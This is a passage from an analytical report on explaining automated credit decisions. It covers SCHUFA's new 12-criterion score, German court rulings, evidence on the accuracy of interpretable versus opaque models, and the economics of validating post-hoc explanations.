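The bank would also have to look for reasons that the letter leaves out. A conventional credit model has a fixed list of inputs, so an attribution tool can vary each one. A written application includes the applicant's name, tone and grammar, and somebody has to think of these factors before testing them. Software can suggest factors, as Arcuschin and colleagues showed, but it may miss some. Testing one factor on all 2,500 loan applications takes 5,000 decisions. The researchers cut about a third of the work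 by stopping early when the result was clear. The bank might have to repeat the tests whenever its supplier updates the model.

A bank can avoid much of this by using a conventional model for the decision and a language model only for the wording. It may lose little accuracy. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), three small language models scored between 0.59 and 0.67 at predicting loan repayment, where guessing would score 0.5. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) also recommends this division of work, in which the language model puts into words an attribution that auditors can check.

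The bank would then have to test whether the attribution identifies the right factors and whether the letter states them accurately. The second test seems easier to pass. When Arunkumar gave three of the smaller models every reason for a refusal, an average of 95 percent of their explanations cited facts that the applicant could change to reverse the decision.

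## SCHUFA's change from about 250 data attributes to 12 criteria

A firm can replace a model that outsiders cannot check instead of adding explanations to it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, did this on March 17, 2026, when it introduced a score that consumers can recompute by adding 12 numbers. SCHUFA is a private company that rates people for banks, phone companies, online shops and landlords. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organizations.

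### The old score

SCHUFA's previous scores dated from 2016 and used about 250 data attributes, according to a client alert on Mondaq. Lecture slides by Blasek (2025) say that consumers received a good deal of general information about these scores and the rough type of calculation, such as "logistic regression", but not which of their personal details counted or how heavily. They also received a percentage called the base score, which is 99.62% in Blasek's example.

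SCHUFA calculated a separate score for each industry, and lenders used those scores instead of the base score. The person in Blasek's example has 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for online shops. Even a perfect explanation of her base score would not have explained a bank's refusal. CK may have had the same problem in Austria, where the agency described her credit standing as good, which didn't fit the refusal.

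The old score was secret, but it may not have been opaque. Logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results, so an employee with the formula could have traced how it produced a score, though slowly. If SCHUFA used this kind of formula, it shortened and published a method its staff could already follow, which is a smaller change than a bank giving up a neural network.

The figures of 250 and 12 also count different things. Payment defaults are one of the 12 criteria, but SCHUFA assesses them using reports from companies, the public debtor register and insolvency announcements. The new score therefore depends on more than 12 facts about a person.

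### Adding up one person's points

The new scale runs from 100 to 999 points, according to SCHUFA. Mondaq's alert gives the minimum as 0, but the lowest value for payment defaults is 100, so nobody with a score can have fewer than 100 points.

SCHUFA's published tables assign points in fixed steps. People without payment defaults get 264 points. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. Having or guaranteeing a property loan earns 55 points, because people with such loans default less often. SCHUFA gives 19 points for a fully repaid instalment loan, nine for never having had one, and none for a loan that is still open. It says an identity check reported by a bank adds 38 points. Expatica, a website for people moving abroad, lists maximums for three other criteria: 36 points for credit lines, 66 for recent instalment loans and 61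 for the time left on existing loans.

Suppose a woman has the following file and gets full points on those three criteria.

| Criterion | Her file | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | 264 |
| Account and credit card inquiries or contracts in the past 12 months | None | 117 | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past 12 months | Two | 71 | 99 |
| Time at current address | Three months | 0 | 94 |
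| Age of oldest credit card | No card | 24 | 81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Ten years | 49 | 69 |
| Property loan or guarantee | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | Reported | 38 | 38 |
| Instalment loan status | Never had one | 9 | 19 |
| Credit lines, recent instalment loans, time left on loans | Full points | 163 | 163 |
| **Total** | | **735** | **999** |

She gets zero points for her address. If she has actually lived there for ten years and SCHUFA has the wrong date, correcting the date would add 63 points under SCHUFA's table. Her total would rise to 798, which is in the top band, starting at 776. The imaginary phone company in the Austrian section could hide a wrong moving date by telling the applicant about her income instead. SCHUFA can't do this with the new score, because she sees the points for all 12 criteria.

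The table also shows rules that a short list of reasons would hide. Under SCHUFA's published rules for credit cards, a new card earns nothing for six months, then 14 points, and 23 points after a year, whereas having no card earns 24. If the woman corrects her address and then takes out her first card, she loses those 24 points and another 35 under SCHUFA's rules for inquiries. If nothing else changes, her score falls from 798 to 739 and she drops out of the top band. A year later the inquiry no longer counts, but her score is still one point lower than if she had never applied.

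People can now argue about this rule because it is public, though publishing it doesn't make it sensible. One consumer quoted by vzbv asked whether living on credit for longer improved the score. Others objected that they lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider.

Outsiders can check some of SCHUFA's claims in the same way. SCHUFA says it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40 percent in its old score for banks to about 20 percent. In SCHUFA's new tables, inquiries for accounts and cards are worth up to 117 points and all other inquiries up to 99, for a total of 216 of 999 points, or about 22 percent. Outsiders can't check the 40 percent figure this way because the old score has no published formula.

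Biallo's *Was bringt der neue Schufa-Score?* (2026), a consumer guide, reports SCHUFA's statement that age is not a criterion. Mondaq's alert lists age among the 12 criteria, but SCHUFA's own tables don't. Up to 244 points do depend on how long someone has had an address, a bank contract and a credit card. If a 22-year-old couldn't sign either kind of contract before he turned 18, he gets at most 23 of the 69 points for his bank contract, and he can't yet have the 59 points that a credit card earns in its fifth year. He therefore misses at least 68 points, however carefully he handles money. One 22-year-old complained to a consumer centre in Saxony that the score treated ordinary features of his age as risks.

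### What pushed SCHUFA to change

SCHUFA first tried adding an explanation to the old model. In October 2022 it launched a free simulator that showed which factors influenced a score, partly in response to a 2018 report on consumer-friendly scoring, according to The Paypers' *Schufa launches score simulator for credit rating transparency* (2022). SCHUFA kept the formula secret, and the technology blog Basic Thinking (2022) judged the tool superficial.

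More than a year later, in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided Case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman because of her poor SCHUFA rating, and she had asked the bureau for her data. According to Aussiedlerbote's *What does the ruling on the Schufa score mean for consumers?*, she received her score and general information about the calculation. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. But a lender usually can't explain how SCHUFA calculated the number, so a refused customer could find that neither firm owed her an explanation.

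The Court closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In that case, SCHUFA owes the customer the kind of explanation the Court described in CK's case in 2025, and Article 22's limits on automated decisions apply to its score.

German courts disagreed about the consequences. Logan reports in *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that a man in Bremen won a case against SCHUFA over its automated scoring. In July 2025, however, Munich's appeal court found no basis for a general ban on automated credit scores and held that the GDPR requires courts to weigh the interests in each case (OLG München, 2025). None of these rulings ordered SCHUFA to use a simpler formula.

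The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, wants both the bureaus that calculate scores and the firms that use them to give consumers detailed information, whether or not the decision is fully automated. It says explanations that only experts can understand don't serve their purpose.

SCHUFA says it introduced the new score because its 2016 scores were out of date, as people now take out more small loans and use comparison websites, and because people want transparency and control over their data. It doesn't mention courts or regulators among its reasons. Mondaq's alert ties the reform to the Court of Justice's rulings, but that is a lawyer's interpretation.

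Changes in shopping and borrowing explain why SCHUFA needed a new model but not why it chose only 12 criteria, since it could have retrained a model with 250 attributes on newer data. The wish for transparency better explains that choice. The 2023 ruling probably strengthened this wish by making secrecy legally risky, but the simulator shows that the pressure began earlier. SCHUFA's internal records from when it chose the 12 criteria would be better evidence than the order of events.

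### What consumers still can't see

A consumer can now recompute a score that her bank may not use. In 2025 SCHUFA postponed the launch of the new score because only a few companies had switched to it, according to an article reproduced by BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, expected enough companies to have switched by the end of March 2026. The German branch of the bank BBVA says in *The new SCHUFA score* that it has switched. But the old and new systems are running side by side, and SCHUFA plans to retire the old one only by the end of 2028. SCHUFA claims that consumers and companies now see the same score, but this is true only of companies that have switched. Anyone refused before the old system is retired has to ask which score the lender received.

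Even the correct score doesn't explain a refusal by itself. It doesn't show the lender's cutoff, so the woman in the example can't tell whether 735 was enough. The lender may also have received information other than the score. SCHUFA says that when it has known someone for more than six months but has no bank contract on file, it calculates a score and warns the lender that it has little information. If someone has an unpaid default, SCHUFA gives no score and reports only that the default exists.

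The table also has a gap for payment defaults. SCHUFA says there that an inquiry from a debt collector lowers the score for 12 months, but it doesn't list by how many points. A person with such an inquiry on record can't recompute her total from the table.

The points also don't show how well the score predicts defaults. To find out whether the simpler score is less accurate, someone would have to calculate the old and new scores for the same people and compare both with who later failed to pay. On its consumer pages, SCHUFA says that statistics support the criteria, for example that people who have recently moved have more payment problems, but it gives no default rates there. Readers have to trust SCHUFA that a recent move deserves zero points rather than 20. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, said in 2019 that it does not supervise credit bureaus or monitor their scoring. vzbv has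 asked lawmakers how they will make sure that the data and models are valid.

vzbv based its criticism on cases that consumer advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. The centres pick out especially striking cases, so these don't show how common the problems are. Several people saw their ratings fall when the new score arrived, although their finances had not changed. When they asked why, some got general explanations and one got no reply at all.

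One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but scored 695. The published table can explain this, because none of the 12 criteria measures wealth or income. He may still think the score is unfair, but a better explanation wouldn't resolve that, because his objection is to the choice of criteria.

Another consumer tried to correct the age of his address. He said SCHUFA required a registration certificate that he would have to pay for, and did not tell him where the wrong date came from. In the worked example, the same correction is worth 63 points. The table made such an error easy to find and showed how it affected the score, but he still needed SCHUFA to fix it.

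vzbv also reports that people feel forced to plan their lives around the score, for instance by staying with an expensive provider. An applicant who knows the rules can improve her score without becoming any more likely to repay, and a rule that many people exploit will predict less well. SCHUFA limits this risk by rewarding things that are hard to fake, such as a bank contract that is 20 years old, but those are also the rules that young people and newcomers find hardest to satisfy.

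### The Federal Court of Justice on who may ask

On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about the old score. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their ratings. SCHUFA sent them tables of scores, rating grades and probabilities of payment, and referred them to its website for more information, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026). In 2025 the appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more, including how it weighted the most important criteria.

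The Federal Court of Justice overturned those orders and sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not examined whether another company relied heavily on each plaintiff's score when it refused or ended a contract. Under the GDPR, a person whose score was not used in this way can still get a copy of her data and recent scores, but she has no right under Article 15(1)(h) to an explanation of the scoring logic.

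Customers would find that hard to prove, since they can't see how a bank reaches its decisions. The court therefore granted them "erhebliche Erleichterungen" (considerable relief) in presenting and proving their case, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). A plaintiff has to show that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that the company made a decision against her at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to produce evidence that it wasn't. Some appeal courts had demanded more from plaintiffs.

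The presumption makes up for much of the vagueness in the 2023 ruling. vzbv had complained, in a statement in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, that nobody had defined in general terms when a score counts as decisive. A refused customer can now rely on two dates, the first of which is in the free data copy.

The limit matters most to people who want to act before anyone refuses them. A man who plans to apply for a mortgage and suspects that SCHUFA's old formula scored him wrongly can correct false entries in his data, but he can't demand the weighting until a lender has turned him down. Someone who never applies because she expects a refusal can't demand it at all, because no lender has made a decision about her. For these people the ruling requires less than the data protection authorities had asked for.

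SCHUFA welcomed the judgment as confirmation of its practice on central points. But according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), the court found the information in SCHUFA's 2023 letters insufficient because it did not transparently explain how SCHUFA had calculated the plaintiffs' scores. If the Dresden court now finds that the scores were decisive, SCHUFA will have to explain them properly. As in the Uber cases, the judges rejected the company's account as inadequate but did not recalculate anything themselves.

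### The new scoring provision

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act applies from November 20, 2026. Parliament passed it as part of the law implementing the Consumer Credit Directive. The older scoring rule had been in doubt since 2023, when the Court of Justice questioned whether it was compatible with the GDPR. vzbv describes the new section as the first comprehensive legal basis for credit scoring in Germany, with more specific requirements on transparency and on the data that bureaus may use.

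It is less clear whether consumers can use it without first being refused. Reuters reports that the new law requires SCHUFA to explain its methods even when a credit or rental application hasn't been harmed. If so, the limit the Federal Court of Justice set in October would lose much of its importance within a month.

vzbv's publications give reasons for doubt. People will still enforce their individual rights under the GDPR, which is where the court found the condition. In its statement in the Lobbyregister, the federation also reads the 2023 ruling as leaving room for national scoring law only where a score is decisive. A court that agreed could read the same condition into Section 37a. vzbv is also unsure whether the section will reliably cover every external credit score.

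The dispute has little practical effect for the new SCHUFA score, since anyone with an account can already see their points. It matters for the old scores that lenders may use until the end of 2028 and for bureaus that haven't published their formulas.

### How far other firms could follow

SCHUFA shows that a large firm can sell banks a score that people can recompute. But its market position makes it a poor guide to how the same choice would affect other firms. SCHUFA has rivals, but a lender that left would lose a source covering nearly every adult in Germany. If the shorter formula predicts defaults slightly less well, lenders bear the resulting losses, and most of them will probably stay. A bank that simplified its own model would bear those losses itself and might lose its best customers to a competitor with a more accurate model.

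Lenders can also make up for any accuracy the score has lost. SCHUFA acknowledges that banks combine its score with other data, so a bank could feed the applicant's 735 points, income and account history into a model that nobody at the bank understands. If the bank refused her, she could recompute her SCHUFA score exactly but would still depend on the bank's post-hoc explanation to learn why.

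## What an interpretable model costs a firm, and when avoiding that cost pays

Unlike SCHUFA, a bank that simplifies its model bears any loss of accuracy itself. Its savings from keeping an opaque model therefore depend on how much accuracy an interpretable one would lose.

### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of missed payments and credit limits. There, she argues, logistic regression or a short list of rules often performs about as well as a neural network or boosted trees (a model that adds up the results of many small decision trees), if someone prepares the inputs carefully.

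Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Because the team could read its models, it found problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models had few inputs. This is one team's experience, but it suggests a firm can lose accuracy by using a model its staff can't read.

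The opposing mathematical argument is that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't beat the best model overall. Babic and Cohen present this argument and Rudin's reply that the two can tie. When many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is often interpretable. The argument also concerns the best model that could exist, while a bank has only the model its staff could build from limited data. A more flexible model can learn chance patterns in that data that don't recur among new applicants.

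Some of Rudin's evidence is about secrecy. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product used in US courts that needs more than 130 factors. But she counts any proprietary model as a black box, and anyone allowed to see COMPAS might be able to follow it. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret product, but it doesn't show how accurate a model too complex to follow would have been.

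Babic and Cohen find the trade-off most plausible for image recognition and for medical forecasts based on genetic data, where a model may have millions of inputs that mean nothing individually. Credit files are mostly tables of meaningful inputs, so lending is a favourable case for Rudin's argument.

### The 2018 FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO invited researchers to predict which homeowners would fall about 90 days behind within two years on a credit line secured on their home, and to explain the predictions. The data covered 10,459 customers who had asked for between $5,000 and $150,000, with 23 inputs for each, according to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020).

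IBM's researchers entered a model with only two rules, each with three conditions. *TED* (2018) gives one of the rules, which requires at least 23 accounts in good standing, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and a revolving balance of no more than 63 percent of the credit limit. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that the two rules were right 72 percent of the time, while the best model of any kind reached about 74 percent.

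A team led from Duke University, which included Rudin, entered a longer points-based model, described in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). The model divides each input into steps and assigns points to each, so that risk can rise sharply in one range and hardly at all in another. For the external risk estimate, everyone on file starts at −1.094. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768, one below 76 adds another 0.595, one below 71 another 0.748, and one below 64 another 0.782. Someone with an estimate of 78 gets −0.326, and someone with 33 gets 1.799. Since none of the added amounts can be negative, a lower estimate can never reduce the predicted risk.

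| Model | Interpretable? | Accuracy | Ranking score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's two rules | Yes | 72% | Not given |
| The Duke-led team's points model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Boosted trees, tested by the Duke-led team | No | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Best model of any kind, according to IBM | Not stated | About 74% | Not given |

These scores support Rudin, though the Duke-led team ran the boosted trees itself, and a specialist might have achieved higher scores with them. The differences are also small enough that chance could explain part of them. If a team tests its model on a quarter of the data, about 2,600 customers, an accuracy of 73 percent has a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points.

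The data also suited simple models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an earlier account of the Duke-led entry, points out that each of the 23 inputs was interpretable and says that most algorithms perform almost equally well on data of this kind. But one of those inputs, the external risk estimate, is a risk score from outside the file, so some of the complexity may lie in how that score is calculated. A refused customer could check IBM's rule in a minute and see that her estimate of 68 was too low, but she still wouldn't know why it was 68.

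The contest is weaker evidence about the quality of explanations. According to *AI Explainability 360*, FICO showed its data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model had predicted. Their accuracy counted for 70 percent of an entry's score and their speed for 30 percent. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objects that the task as stated didn't require good explanations, because an accurate but uninterpretable algorithm might have solved it. FICO's test with its own staff partly addresses that objection, but it didn't include refused customers looking for mistakes in their files.

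### Measurements on a larger credit dataset

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compared models on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The models used 518 inputs, compared with the challenge's 23, to predict whether each person would default within two years. The table gives results for people held out of the training data.

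| Model | Inputs | Average squared error (lower is better) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 518 | 0.0934 | 0.867 |
| Better of two neural networks | 518 | 0.0950 | 0.864 |
| Logistic regression | 518 | 0.0955 | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression on one commercial credit score | 1 | 0.1031 | 0.843 |
| Linear regression | 5 | 0.1103 | Not given |

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, did almost as well as boosted trees when it had all 518 inputs. The five-input model did much worse, and was less accurate than even a single commercial score. Logistic regression with the full set of inputs closed about seven-eighths of the gap in squared error between the five-input model and boosted trees. On these data, restricting the number of inputs reduced accuracy far more than requiring the model to add them up.

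This only partly supports Rudin, because a sum of 518 weighted inputs is hardly interpretable. A patient employee could trace it, but no applicant could use it. The most relevant comparison would be a points table of perhaps 20 or 30 inputs that experts chose and prepared, as the Duke-led team did. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess let software pick their five inputs, and report that their conclusions held when they allowed more. In the FinRegLab study, Blattner and colleagues also found that complex models were generally fairer and more accurate than simpler ones.

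### Babic and Cohen's case for an open trade-off

Babic and Cohen think lawmakers should decide openly how much accuracy to give up for an interpretable model. Lawmakers avoid that decision when they require explanations but accept post-hoc ones, because such a law implies that firms can keep their most accurate models while people still learn the real reasons for the models' decisions. Babic and Cohen argue that people don't learn the real reasons, because post-hoc explanations are not unique, not sincere, and produced after the fact.

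The article illustrates the first problem with a hypothetical law school that uses a neural network to choose students by their grades and test scores. The school explains each rejection with a simple rule that fits the network's behaviour for applicants with similar grades and scores. Two rejected applicants who compare letters could find that the rule in each letter would have admitted the other applicant.

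A story about a judge's clerk illustrates the other two problems. A prisoner who has been denied parole asks why. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone released had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that he was denied parole because he hadn't. The pattern fits the decisions, but the clerk has no reason to think it influenced the judge.

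The story of the clerk and the judge describes well a tool that fits a simple model to an opaque one and reports the fit as the reason. It describes counterfactuals less well, because a bank can test them on its real model, as if the clerk could have the judge rehear the case with a diploma added. Even then, several different counterfactuals can be true of the same decision.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that people often find their reasons afterward too. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) attributes a version of this reply to Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, who argues that people aren't good at explaining their decisions and that observing a system's outputs over time may be a better check. Babic and Cohen discuss a related position held by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who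 argues that a lender owes a refused borrower a justification, meaning a legitimate reason consistent with the data, even if that reason didn't produce the refusal. Courts work somewhat like this, since an appeal judge reviews the reasons in the written judgment and doesn't investigate what the trial judge was thinking.

Babic and Cohen answer that the law tolerates after-the-fact justifications from judges because judges can't reliably report their own motives, and nobody should have to do the impossible. An interpretable model makes it possible to state the factors that produced a decision, so that excuse doesn't apply. They also point out that a justification can hide discrimination. A judge might cite lack of remorse in every harsh sentence for a Black defendant and never mention it when sentencing white defendants. Each judgment would contain an acceptable reason, so the discrimination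 would be visible only across cases.

For credit decisions, Regulation B and the GDPR both require the real reason, not merely a legitimate one. The comparison with people matters more when a firm's alternative to an opaque model is a human underwriter. An underwriter who can't say why she made a decision wouldn't give the applicant a better explanation than the model, and nobody could rerun her decision to test it.

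Babic and Cohen propose that firms use an interpretable model unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. They oppose a general ban on opaque models because they think it would hold back innovation. They would consider stricter rules for criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, even if those rules reduced accuracy somewhat. Nicholson Price, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2025, makes a similar distinction and suggests that performance matters more than interpretability for many medical systems.

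Lending has features of both groups, though it seems a good candidate for the default. Babic and Cohen consider post-hoc explanations especially harmful in lending, because a refused borrower wants to know what to change and whether to blame the lender. The measurements above suggest the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model may be small. Under their default, a bank would have to show that loss on its own data before using an opaque model.

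### Two economic models of explanation rules

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess used their credit data to test a theory of how a regulator should control opaque models. In the theory, a lender wants the most accurate score and a regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between racial groups. The regulator can't understand the lender's full model. It can either restrict the lender to a simple model with a few inputs and control that model completely, or allow any model and set the weights in a summary that describes the scores in terms of a few inputs.

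When the two sides want different scores for the same applicants, the second option is better for the regulator if:

min over β of E[(f − f* − x·β)²]  <  min over γ of E[(f* − z·γ)²]

- f is the lender's ideal score for an applicant, and f* is the regulator's.
- x contains the few inputs in the summary, and β the weights on them.
- z contains the inputs allowed in the simple model, and γ the weights on them.
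- E is the average over all applicants.

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary can't capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model can't capture. A regulator should therefore allow opaque models when its disagreement with the lender is easier to describe than a good credit score is.

For example, suppose having a home-equity credit line predicts repayment in good times and default in a recession. The lender plans for average conditions and the regulator worries about recessions, so they disagree about that input but agree about past defaults. A summary based on the credit line lets the regulator address the disagreement, while one based on past defaults does not, even if past defaults explain more of the score.

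The researchers tested this with a regulator that wanted equal treatment of minority applicants. All the summaries used five inputs.

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Five-input model that the lender chooses | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Five-input model that the regulator chooses | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
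| Any model, with a summary of the inputs that best predict repayment | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Any model, with a summary of the inputs that best predict group membership | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

An opaque model with the right summary was fairer and more accurate than either simple model. This is good evidence that interpretable models aren't always better for the public. But a model with only five inputs is a weak benchmark. The last model in the table has the same squared error as the regression on one commercial credit score, and the researchers don't report how that regression would have treated minority applicants.

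In a second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession, and the lender gave recessions a weight of 20 percent. The paper concludes that both sides preferred the constrained opaque model to any simple one, but its figures show that the lender is better off with the opaque model only if the alternative is a simple model that the regulator dictates. With the lender's weights, the average squared error is about 0.131 for the opaque model under the better-targeted summary, compared with 0.142 for the regulator's simple model and about 0.123 for the five-input model that the lender would choose itself.

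The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does, knows how their aims differ, and receives an accurate summary. A lender that never tested its explanations, or tuned them to hide something, doesn't meet the last condition. The summary goes to the regulator and describes applicants in general, so it wouldn't help an applicant find an error in her file. The result therefore supports using opaque models under competent inspection, but not sending out reasons that nobody has checked.

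Mohammadi and colleagues model two competing firms that sell a product that relies on AI, such as loans. Each firm first decides how much to explain, then sets the product's quality, and then its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality and explanations. A policymaker chooses a level of explanation, from none to full, and either makes it compulsory or leaves each firm free to offer it.

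In this model, requiring explanations often makes society better off. Under some conditions, however, an optional rule or no rule does equally well, and requiring full explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off. Such a requirement removes one way the firms can differ, so they may have to compete harder on price. Letting them differ can prevent a price war that neither could sustain and give customers with different tastes more choice.

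Mohammadi and colleagues set the cost of adopting explanation tools at zero, because good ones are free to download. This fits the charge that post-hoc explanations are cheap, but it leaves out the cost of checking them. They also treat an explanation as a feature that customers enjoy and rank it by how much it reveals, so it is unclear where an explanation that reveals a lot but is wrong would rank. Their model suits a shopper choosing between two services better than a refused borrower, who is no longer a customer and has a legal right to the reasons.

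### Three strategies and their payoffs

Neither theory asks whether it pays a firm to test its explanations. A simple comparison can, using these yearly amounts:

- D is what the firm gains from the opaque model's extra accuracy.
- v is the cost of validating its reasons.
- p is the chance that an authority catches it using untested reasons.
- F is the penalty if that happens.
- e is what the firm loses through errors that validation would have found.

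A firm with an interpretable model has a baseline payoff of 0. A firm with an opaque model gets D − v if its reasons are validated and D − pF − e if they are untested. Suppose D is $4 million, v is $1 million, F is $20 million and e is $0.3 million.

| Strategy | D = 4, p = 2% | D = 4, p = 10% | D = 0.5, p = 2% | D = 0, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opaque model, validated reasons | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
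| Opaque model, untested reasons | 3.3 | 1.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The firm does best by not testing its reasons when the chance of getting caught is 2 percent, but testing is better at 10 percent. The two strategies break even at 3.5 percent, where pF + e = v. The accuracy gain, D, isn't in that condition, so its size doesn't affect whether a firm with an opaque model should test its reasons.

The values are invented, but a D of $4 million is plausible for a large lender whose only alternative is a very simple model. Suppose 100,000 people a year apply for a card and 15 percent of them would default. In Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's figures for a good economy, the opaque model approves 53.4 percent of future defaulters and 89.7 percent of people who would repay. The five-input model approves 63.2 percent and 88.2 percent. The opaque model would therefore prevent about 1,470 defaults and add about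 1,230 good customers. If a default costs $2,500 and a good customer earns the lender $250 a year, the gain is about $4 million.

A better interpretable model would reduce that gain. If one came as close to boosted trees as the logistic regression with 518 inputs did, and profits followed squared error, D would fall to about $0.5 million and the interpretable model would be the best of the three strategies. When D is close to zero, a firm gains almost nothing from an opaque model but still takes on the expense of validation or the risk of a penalty.

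The comparison separates what a firm saves by not validating its explanations from what it saves by not switching to an interpretable model. Critics of post-hoc explanations tend to combine the two. If authorities required validation, the firm in the first column would lose $0.3 million a year and keep its opaque model. If they rejected all post-hoc explanations, it would lose $3.3 million a year. Untested explanations keep a firm from switching to an interpretable model only when D is between 0.7 and 1. Below that range, the firm would choose the interpretable model anyway, and above it, the firm would rather pay for validation than switch. For most values of D, then, a firm that leaves its explanations untested avoids the cost of checking them.

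Penalties in practice may be much smaller than $20 million. The CFPB reported no fine for the auto lenders whose reasons its examiners questioned, and told them to test their methods. If a firm that gets caught only has to pay for the tests it skipped, F equals v, and leaving the reasons untested is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 70 percent. A regulator that wants firms to test voluntarily would have to penalize them for the years they didn't test.

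The loss from missed errors is harder to estimate, because a firm that never tests the reasons it gives doesn't know how many errors it misses. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin notes that if 1 percent of entries are mistyped, over half of the files will contain at least one error. At that rate, about 73 percent of files with 130 entries would contain an error, compared with 11 percent of files with 12. An error in a long list usually matters less than one in a short list, and most credit data arrive electronically rather than being typed in. But some errors will still lead to refusals, and an applicant is unlikely to find the error in her file if the notice gives the wrong reason.

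Applicants also bear most of the harm. In the example above, the lender loses $250 when it wrongly refuses a good customer, but she may lose the chance to buy a car she needs for work. Since e includes only the firm's losses, a firm can correctly conclude that testing isn't worth its cost, even when the benefit to applicants would be far greater. Explanation duties exist partly to correct this mismatch, but they do so only if p and F are large enough.

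Firms may also keep opaque models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Rudin argues that companies which charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers discovered that three rules would predict as well. A bank that scores its own applicants sells no predictions, so it has less to lose from a simple model, though it may still worry that competitors will copy it. Babic and Cohen suggest that habit is another reason, because many computer scientists trained on neural networks and use what they know. A firm may therefore have an opaque model even though D is zero, and its staff may sincerely believe that an interpretable one would be less accurate.

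### Whether competition selects against legible institutions

Some critics argue that this cost has effects beyond any single firm. If institutions must spend money to let people inside and outside them follow how they decide, those that do so will lose customers and investment to those that don't, until most important decisions come from institutions nobody can follow. On this view, competition can produce this result even if no manager wants it, because it removes those who resist.

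*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument, about AI in general, that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that need weakens, and so do controls such as voting and consumer choice. The paper also argues that organizations that keep people involved may lose out to competitors that don't, and that as people lose influence in one area, they can lose it faster in others.

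The competitive pressure they describe to reduce human involvement could also make institutions harder to understand. But their argument is mainly about whether institutions depend on people, rather than whether people can understand them. A lender that decided every application with a published points table and employed no underwriters would be easy to understand, even though it hardly needed human judgment. The paper is also theoretical, so it can't establish that lenders with opaque models are displacing those with interpretable ones.

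Competition can have that effect in lending only if opaque models are noticeably more profitable. The credit data don't settle whether they are. Boosted trees perform much better than a model with five inputs, but the gap between opaque and interpretable models nearly disappears in the FICO challenge. Where the gap is small, a lender that uses an interpretable model gives up little, and may gain from finding its own mistakes sooner, as Rudin's team did in New York.

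Competition also rewards whatever the law makes profitable. In the payoff table, a lender that skips testing is the most profitable of the three when the chance of detection is 2 percent. At 10 percent, it earns $1.3 million less than a lender that tests, so the same market would favour the more careful lender. This objection is weaker if firms can move to a country with laxer rules or persuade lawmakers to relax them. The second possibility is an example of Kulveit and colleagues' concern that economic power shapes political decisions. The objection is also weaker if the regulator is losing capacity to examine lenders, as in the United States since 2025, because that lowers p, the chance of detection, for every lender.

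Customer demand could also push firms to explain their decisions. In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, unregulated firms sometimes all choose to offer the same level of explanation because customers will pay for it. That seems unlikely to protect refused applicants, since few people choose a lender by how well it explains refusals. The people a credit bureau scores aren't even its customers. SCHUFA made its scoring easier to understand anyway, but it had few competitors that could threaten it.

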